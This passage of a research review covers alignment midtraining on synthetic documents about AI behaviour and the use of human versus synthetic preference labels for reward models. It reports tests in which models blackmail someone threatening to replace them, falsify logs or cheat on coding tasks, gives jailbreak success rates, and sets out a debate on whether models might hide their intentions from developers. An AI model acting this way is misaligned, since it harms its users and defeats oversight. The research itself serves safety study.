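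The full paper replaced the original five attack tests with eight, including one in which another model repeatedly refines the attack. It also counted most attacks as successful if any of five sampled answers was harmful. On these tests, attacks on the 1.7-billion-parameter models succeeded 14% to 19% of the time, depending on their pretraining. The difference in values was also much smaller at this size, with early reflections scoring only about 4 points higher than late ones on the dilemmas. The larger models were also trained on more data, so the experiment cannot show whether size or data made timing matter more.

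The early and late runs are also not perfectly matched. The late stage took nearly three times as many steps as the ordinary final stage it replaced, and its learning rate fell to zero. The early and late reflections therefore differed in how far each update could move the weights. The researchers ran each condition once. They scored values from the probabilities a model gave to fixed answers, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

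This is still better evidence for an effect of timing than the language-model experiments on primacy described earlier, which changed both the order and the amount of data. It also fits the success of late documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, if late training is enough to teach answers close to the documents but early training helps with less familiar cases.

### Tests further from the documents

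In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with part of the same document collection on a more capable model, about the size of the small reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 positive documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of negative ones. A third skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

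On the questions from the original experiment, the model trained on positive documents did best and the one trained on negative documents did worst. The differences were smaller than before, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the earlier models had, which left less room for a difference.

On chat tests, the models trained on positive and negative documents mostly scored about the same, with two exceptions. The model trained on positive documents was less likely to blackmail a person who threatened to replace it, and the model trained on negative documents did better on hard trade-offs involving human well-being.

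The final tests were agentic, meaning that the model had to carry out a task and had chances to misbehave, for example by falsifying a log or cheating on an impossible coding problem. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

Chat scores were at least as high with either kind of document as with none. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour, however the story ends, makes the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. But the comparison model had no extra training at this stage. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would test whether the subject of the documents mattered.

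The researchers also caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of documents, or documents added earlier, might have a more lasting effect. Higher scores could mean that a model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers call the results preliminary and remain hopeful about other versions of the method.

Other results also suggest that the documents work best on the subjects they cover. Tice and colleagues added fiction during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction reduced misalignment much less than documents written around the test scenarios, even though it contained about 880 million tokens. The scenario documents hardly changed the models' scores on a general personality test.

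*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar limit with an invented shipping company. The model had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run, following a charter with seven clauses. Midtraining documents covered all seven clauses, but the later examples of the task demonstrated only five of the clauses.

The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed a model applying those two clauses. This is discouraging for developers who hope to teach principles for situations they cannot demonstrate.

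### What later training undoes

Other researchers have reported that language models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour after further training, an effect called alignment elasticity. Tice and colleagues looked for it by training their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed roughly where assistant training had left them. An early draft had reported a return towards the rates before assistant training, but this disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with much more data.

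In experiments by Minder and colleagues, further training on an unrelated subject did more damage. After 60,000 examples about chemistry, all their models did worse on values, though those with early reflections kept their lead. Plain harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data largely restored both values and refusals.

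Neither of these tests gave the model evidence against its prior, though training on harmful advice comes closer to doing so. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all of the models became misaligned on other subjects too. Training on the positive documents did not consistently prevent this.

The shipping experiment tested correction most directly. Baines and colleagues trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and chose profit 92% of the time after the profit documents, so the documents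 had determined what the model learned from the ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. Fewer than 100,000 tokens of contrary examples had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. Models of other sizes were similarly sensitive, and remained so when the researchers varied the number of documents.

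This result is less surprising than the token counts suggest. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so all the examples that distinguished between the motives supported the same one. They also demonstrated the task used in the test, whereas the documents mostly described it. Even so, a small amount of targeted data reversed the planted preference, so the preference was not locked in.

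The model's statements about itself changed much less. After the contrary examples, the model trained on the charter documents retained its knowledge of the clauses and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so an audit based only on interviews would have missed the reversal.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence even when no training examples contradicted them. In a version of the test with a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable option anyway. OpenAI similarly found that little of the documents' effect remained after reasoning training, except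 on the questions closest to them.

Later training can also bring out a prior that was barely visible. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with early reflections chose risky actions in the dilemmas only 3 points less often than the one without. After assistant training, the gap grew to 18 points, but only when the assistant's training answers resembled the reflections, not when they were ordinary answers to the same prompts. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding. The early reflections seem to have made the model learn certain values faster from later examples, so their effect depended on those examples being consistent with the reflections.

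### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Model size | Synthetic text | When added | Later training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if late | Throughout, or near the end | Conversations and DPO | Questions close to the documents |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 0.34 billion tokens | After pretraining | Reasoning examples and reinforcement learning | The same questions, then chat and agentic tasks |
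| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 and 3 billion | About 2.7 billion tokens for the larger model | Throughout, at the end, or both | Conversations matching the reflections | Constitution questions, new dilemmas, jailbreaks |
| Baines and colleagues | Mostly 12 to 110 billion | Up to 1 billion tokens | Midtraining | Instructions, then task examples or reinforcement learning | The trained task, with motives in conflict |

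Both experiments drew on the same collection of documents, so the kind of document cannot explain why the effect was large in the first row and small in the second. The distance of the tests probably explains part of the difference, because the effect at OpenAI was clearest on the questions that both experiments used. Reasoning training is another likely cause. The role of model size is harder to judge because the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for agentic tests.

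If reward models respond in the same way, the subject of the preference pairs should matter more than their number. Most pairs compare ordinary answers to ordinary requests and give little information about how an AI should act when it could deceive its developers. A planted assumption about that could survive many ordinary pairs, but a few hundred pairs about the disputed behaviour might reverse it. This is a guess, because the shipping models learned by imitating examples and a reward model learns from comparisons. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so someone could test this by building reward models on them.

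### Whether the documents could backfire

The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that more capable models may react badly to synthetic documents about AI behaviour. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, so a model might recognise these stories and articles as fabricated because nothing else in the training data refers to them. It would also have learned from genuine text that developers worry about controlling AI.

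The post compares the model's position to a familiar story in which a child discovers that their parents raised them on a false picture of the world, and rebels. A model that took on the child's role might distrust its developers and hide its intentions from them. This attitude might also be hard to remove because it would date from pretraining.

One reply objected that there is no evidence for this, and argued that a model which starts with good values has less reason to resent its training than one that acquires other values first and then has them changed. It also cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which a source's apparent reliability made little difference to whether synthetic documents implanted a belief.

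The post's author answered that the same study found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world, and that the model represented them differently from real knowledge. The study also used only about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion. The author still accepted that the evidence for the worry was weak.

Another commenter questioned the timing, because a model in pretraining has little awareness of its own situation and would have to remember the documents in detail and reconsider them much later. By then it would have seen synthetic text written for many other purposes and would have no obvious reason to resent this part. The author thought a model might store real and synthetic documents differently during pretraining and draw on that difference once assistant training had given it a personality.

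The objection applies more strongly to a fabricated news report about a well-behaved AI, which makes a false claim about the world, than to a reflection on a real document, which mostly expresses a value. The post recommends stating ethical principles openly over trying to change a model's beliefs about the world. Developers could also repeat genuine documents that portray AI well, if enough exist. The author and both critics supported telling the model during training that the stories are synthetic and what they are for.

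## Adding human labels to model-written ones

In the shipping experiment, 164 targeted examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents. Developers who add human labels to synthetic ones seldom know which of the model's errors to target, so they usually buy a general sample of judgements and hope it corrects them.

Model-written labels often need a lot of correction. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) found that language models not trained to judge did 9% to 36% worse than trained reward models on comparisons similar to the reward models' training data. Starting with borrowed data is also established practice. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta's Llama 2 team started its reward models on public preference data while it was still collecting its own human annotations. Much of that public data recorded human choices, but a team could start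 the same way with synthetic labels.

### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. The study used three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. A small model wrote the answers for the synthetic data, and a larger one voted 32 times on each pair. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for conversation and 2 cents for summaries, nearly all of it for the voting. The researchers priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on an earlier crowdwork project. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 synthetic ones.

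Each base model learned to imitate the preferred answers and then trained on the preference pairs with DPO, without a separate reward model. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from human-labelled collections. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's answer.

Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rate levelled off or fell. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on conversation dropped from 0.88 to 0.79, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data helped little at these budgets. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, the best human data set beat synthetic data's highest win rate on conversation for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo, and on summaries its win rate never matched that of synthetic data.

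Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and a small amount of human data made it much worse.

| Human-labelled pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages an existing skill before there is enough data to improve on it. A developer who bought 230 human pairs and saw the win rate halve might give up on human data too early. A model already trained on synthetic summaries might also get worse at first, though nobody has tested that.

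A model that wrote exactly like the reference summaries would win about half its comparisons, so Qwen's win rate of 0.53 means it roughly matched the human-labelled collection it learned from. Llama reached 0.72 with synthetic data, either because its summaries were better than the references or because the judge is biased toward the way language models write. Two of the researchers checked 50 summary comparisons by hand. The judge agreed with one of them 78% of the time and with the other 66%, while they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. These results are reassuring about the judge, but 50 comparisons is a small sample for a task on which people often disagree.

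The results for mixtures of human and synthetic data matter most to a developer who plans to add human labels later. The researchers put 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget into human data and the rest into synthetic data. Most mixtures did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and several did worse than both. On summaries, Llama scored between 0.52 and 0.56 with the mixtures, 0.59 with human data alone, and 0.72 with synthetic data alone.

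The 99% mixture contained about 9,900 human pairs and 6,700 synthetic ones. It had nearly all the data of the pure human run, plus thousands of synthetic pairs, which had worked better by themselves. Simple pooling, as in the counting example, would put the result somewhere between those of the pure human and pure synthetic runs. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that each source dilutes the other. The two kinds of summary may also have taught conflicting habits, since the human ones often leave out the final full stop. Every pair counted at full weight, so the experiment doesn't test weighting a model's labels by their accuracy, as the preference learners did.

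Each run also mixed its sources in a single training set, so no model learned from synthetic data first and human data afterwards. A win rate measures overall quality, so it could rise while a particular assumption from the synthetic data remained unchanged.

### High agreement on the wrong target

Synthetic data can look much better than it is when the test data is synthetic too. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, then had language models from four families write an answer aimed at each level. Another model scored the answers on logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (memorable wording). Simple predictors then learned to tell an answer's level from those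 scores.

| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Top answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.947 | 89.5% |
| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.759 | 80.0% |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25.4% |

Guessing would give a rank correlation of about 0 and identify the top answer 25% of the time.

A score of 0.947 on held-out synthetic answers doesn't show that the predictor can recognize answers people like, because each label records only the level of popularity the writing model was meant to produce. The predictor learns language models' priors about popular answers, and the test answers reflect the same priors.

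The models were wrong about what earns votes mostly because they overvalued logic. When they aimed for more votes, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. On the real sites, answers with more explicit logic got slightly fewer votes, while answers with more emotional appeal and memorable wording got more. The predictor trained on real answers still ranked the synthetic ones fairly well, presumably because the models also added emotion and memorable wording when aiming higher. If all three qualities rise together in the synthetic answers, it is impossible to tell from those answers alone which one readers respond to. The predictors trained on synthetic answers relied more on logic.

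The drop from 0.947 to −0.073 makes the failure look larger than it was, because votes are hard to predict from these scores. Even a predictor trained on real answers reached only 0.359 on real answers. The predictor trained on synthetic answers had none of that modest ability.

Votes are also a poor standard for good behaviour. They depend on who sees an answer, when it appears and what the site's regulars enjoy, and Zhang and colleagues treat them as a measure of engagement rather than preference. In their side-by-side comparison, readers chose the synthetic answer over the real one in 60% of 134 pairs, although they nearly always thought the real answer more human. Adjusting a reward to match votes could move it away from what those readers preferred.

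*Human or Synthetic?* has a similar result. One of its human data sets consists of preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and training on it left all three base models with lower win rates than before. The judge was a model and may share other models' bias toward explicit logic, which would exaggerate the failure. Still, the result is a good reason to check how a human data set was made before using it to correct anything.

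### Sending people to the likely mistakes

If general human labels are expensive and easily diluted, a developer can try to use them only where the model was wrong. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The program then ranks the training pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agree with their labels. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair that the language model labeled correctly. Weak agreement or disagreement suggests a mistake, so people label pairs from the bottom of the ranking. The next reward model trains on the corrected pairs and those whose original labels seem correct, and the cycle repeats.

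This approach matched the accuracy of full human labelling on two standard preference data sets, with 6% to 7% of the human work. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who starts with synthetic labels, but it depends on the language model getting the general pattern right and making mistakes only in exceptional cases.

Adding correct human labels can make the estimate worse when the pattern itself is wrong, as in the counting example. A language model favours the cautious answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, while people would favour it in 400. Suppose caution is the only feature of the answers that the reward model detects. It learns to favour caution, so it agrees with the 800 cautious labels and disagrees with the other 200. The developer keeps the 800 and sends the other 200 pairs to people, whose labels replace the model's. If people's choices are unrelated to the model's,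 they favour caution in 40% of those pairs, or 80. That brings the number of cautious labels to 880. Although every human label is correct, the estimated share of pairs in which people favour caution rises from 80% to 88%, further from the true 40%.

A real reward model would respond to more than caution, so the effect would be weaker. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues also ask people to check a small sample of the safe-looking labels, less than 0.1% of the data, before relying on them. In the example, people would reject 60% of those labels, so even a few dozen checks would expose the problem. A narrower bias could go undetected. In a set of 100,000 pairs, the sample has fewer than 100, and if one pair in fifty involves caution, only about two of the sampled pairs would test for the bias.

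In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, PrefVLM, to train simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a door or closing a drawer. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, labelled clips of the robot's behaviour by comparing them with a description of the task. PrefVLM kept the labels that matched the reward model's predictions and reversed those that strongly contradicted them. People labelled a random sample of the uncertain ones in between. With 1,000 human labels, the method did at least as well as a standard one that used 2,000.

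The vision-language model's labels alone did not produce a working robot. Adding the filter without any human labels hardly helped, and Ghosh and colleagues report that it amplified the errors, much as one would expect from the counting example. Giving people randomly chosen pairs to label still beat the standard method with the same number of human labels, but the full method did better. So some of the saving in human labels came from having model labels at all, and some from choosing which pairs people labeled.

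PrefVLM also used the human labels to retrain part of the vision-language model, which improved the model's later labels. When the researchers left out a second training objective that taught the model how the robot's actions changed the scene, the success rate rose at first and then fell. They explain that the human labels described the robot's clumsy early behaviour and became less relevant as the robot improved. Any project that collects its human labels in one batch and continues training afterwards therefore risks relying on outdated corrections.

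*Skywork-Reward-V2* has a better way to find confident mistakes. In each of eight rounds, it tested the current reward model on pairs that people had verified, so a mistake on those pairs would show up however certain the model was. For each error, a program retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large unverified pool. Language models then labelled those pairs, using similar human-verified examples in the prompt. The method can still miss a bias if no verified pair tests it.

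In the first round, the developers measured the effect of each part separately. Having language models alone check the data raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Putting human-verified examples into the language models' prompts raised the score 0.9 points above what their unaided labels achieved, at little extra cost. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

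The gain from human labels also depended on what the annotators were given. Their work raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4 when they had only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the type of task and the qualities to look for, and to 74.2 when they also had search engines, language-model assistants and a detailed protocol. But a language model had drafted the notes. People edited and verified them and made the final decision, but a model's priors about what makes a good answer could still have influenced the labels that were supposed to check those priors, and the comparison didn't test for that.

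After the eight rounds, the developers extended the method to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One of their filters kept a pair's existing label whenever the current reward model agreed with it, so this step could not catch errors that the label and the reward model shared. Fein and colleagues still found biases in the finished models, such as favouring a user's wrong suggestion.

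### Small doses and direct repairs

A few biased pairs can have a large effect on a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 72,000 preference pairs, none of which contained lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was preferred. They tested the trained reward models on 200 new pairs of this kind for each format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

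| Biased pairs added | Bold answer preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest dose was about 100 pairs, and the largest in the table was about 500. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma needed around 100,000 general pairs to narrow the gap they had inherited from their base models. The doses were so effective because the two responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, and the rest of the data gave no evidence about formatting. Responses in ordinary preference pairs differ in dozens of ways at once, so each pair gives much weaker evidence about any single quality.

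This matters for synthetic data because GPT-4 was more biased than people towards bold text and lists, and was also biased towards emojis and links, which people did not favour. A small share of its labels could pass those biases on to a reward model. The same sensitivity should help with corrections, since a few hundred human-checked pairs that isolate one quality might undo such a bias. But those pairs would have to outweigh any existing labels that reinforced the bias, and the experiment had removed such labels.

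Deleting the suspect data is less reliable. The reward model with no bold text in its training pairs still preferred bold in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. That is only slightly more than chance could produce, but the base model is a plausible source of the preference. Deletion also removes a lot of useful data.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce reward models' biases toward length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness by adding training pairs that count against them. They first had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and people and reward models compared the two versions. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in about 39% of cases. The researchers then took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to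 the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the results.

Disagreement with people fell to 32.5% on average. It fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often. The added pairs always penalised the quality in question, so they pushed both rates too low relative to people's. Human judgements were needed to discover this, even though the corrective pairs required no new human labels.

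Repairs can also have unintended effects. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared a public reward model with a later version that other developers had trained on data designed to reduce several biases. The later version chose answers with bold text less often (77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%) but chose answers with lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

Fein and colleagues repaired finished reward models without retraining them. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, works on h, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes an answer's score. To find the direction for length, they averaged h over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then removed it from every answer:

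h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the score is w · h, where w is the last layer's list of weights, the new score is

r_new = r − (w · p)(p · h).

The second factor, p · h, measures how strongly the model represents the answer as long-winded, and w · p measures how much the score depends on that. The repair subtracts their product from the score and leaves the rest unchanged.

This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. When the researchers scored 64 candidate answers to each prompt, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Removing all three directions together lowered accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by less than a point. Several of the newer reward models had started with a bias against long answers, which the researchers attribute to earlier attempts to stop models from favouring them.

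Subtracting a single direction did not cleanly remove two of the biases. Removing a direction for agreement with the user made the reward models less likely to endorse a wrong suggestion, but it also made them less likely to endorse a right one, or caused other losses. Sensitivity to the style of particular language models was too entangled with other features for a single direction to capture. Both biases are plausible candidates for lock-in, but these results don't establish it, because a few thousand well-chosen human labels would change w and h together and might remove a bias that subtracting one direction cannot. The flattery result of Bharadwaj and colleagues doesn't confirm that agreement is especially hard to remove either, because their repair overcorrected and concerned a flattering tone instead of wrong answers.

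### The missing test of order

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on synthetic labels first. A direct test would apply the shuffled-order comparison described earlier to a reward model's synthetic and human pairs. Two searches of research preprints found no such experiment, though a small or obscure one may exist.

The closest study is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which describes training preference models first on millions of comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, and then on much smaller task-specific sets. The early stage generally helped, especially in larger models with few later examples, but the form of that stage mattered. In the ranked version, the model learned to score the better of two texts higher. In the binary version, it learned to tell whether a "good" or "bad" label fitted each text, which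 does not commit it to a single ranking.

Models that started with the binary version were about 5 points more accurate than those that started with the ranking version after 500 pairs of later data, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The researchers suspect that an early ranking has to be partly unlearned when the later task ranks things differently. The shrinking gap suggests that the ranking only delays learning, but with just two averages, the gap could equally be levelling off above zero. Both versions came before the later data, so the comparison tests the form of the early data, not its position in training.

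The early labels there came from people. In one variation, a language model wrote the worse text in every Reddit pair. Training on these pairs transferred better to two later tasks, possibly because those tasks also contained model-written text. *WorldPM* (2025) reports a much larger version of the two-stage approach, with 15 million examples from online forums and models of up to 72 billion parameters. The first stage improved results after later preference training by more than 5% on many subtasks. Again, the comparison was with models that skipped the first stage.

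*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) used nearly the opposite order. It first trained a language model on human labels to judge answers, then continued with rounds of training on synthetic judgements the model generated. The result was not clearly better than doing the rounds without any human labels. The later synthetic data may have erased the effect of the human labels, or both versions may have reached the same level on a general benchmark. Finding out would require tracking a specific preference on which the human labels and the synthetic judgements disagreed through each round.
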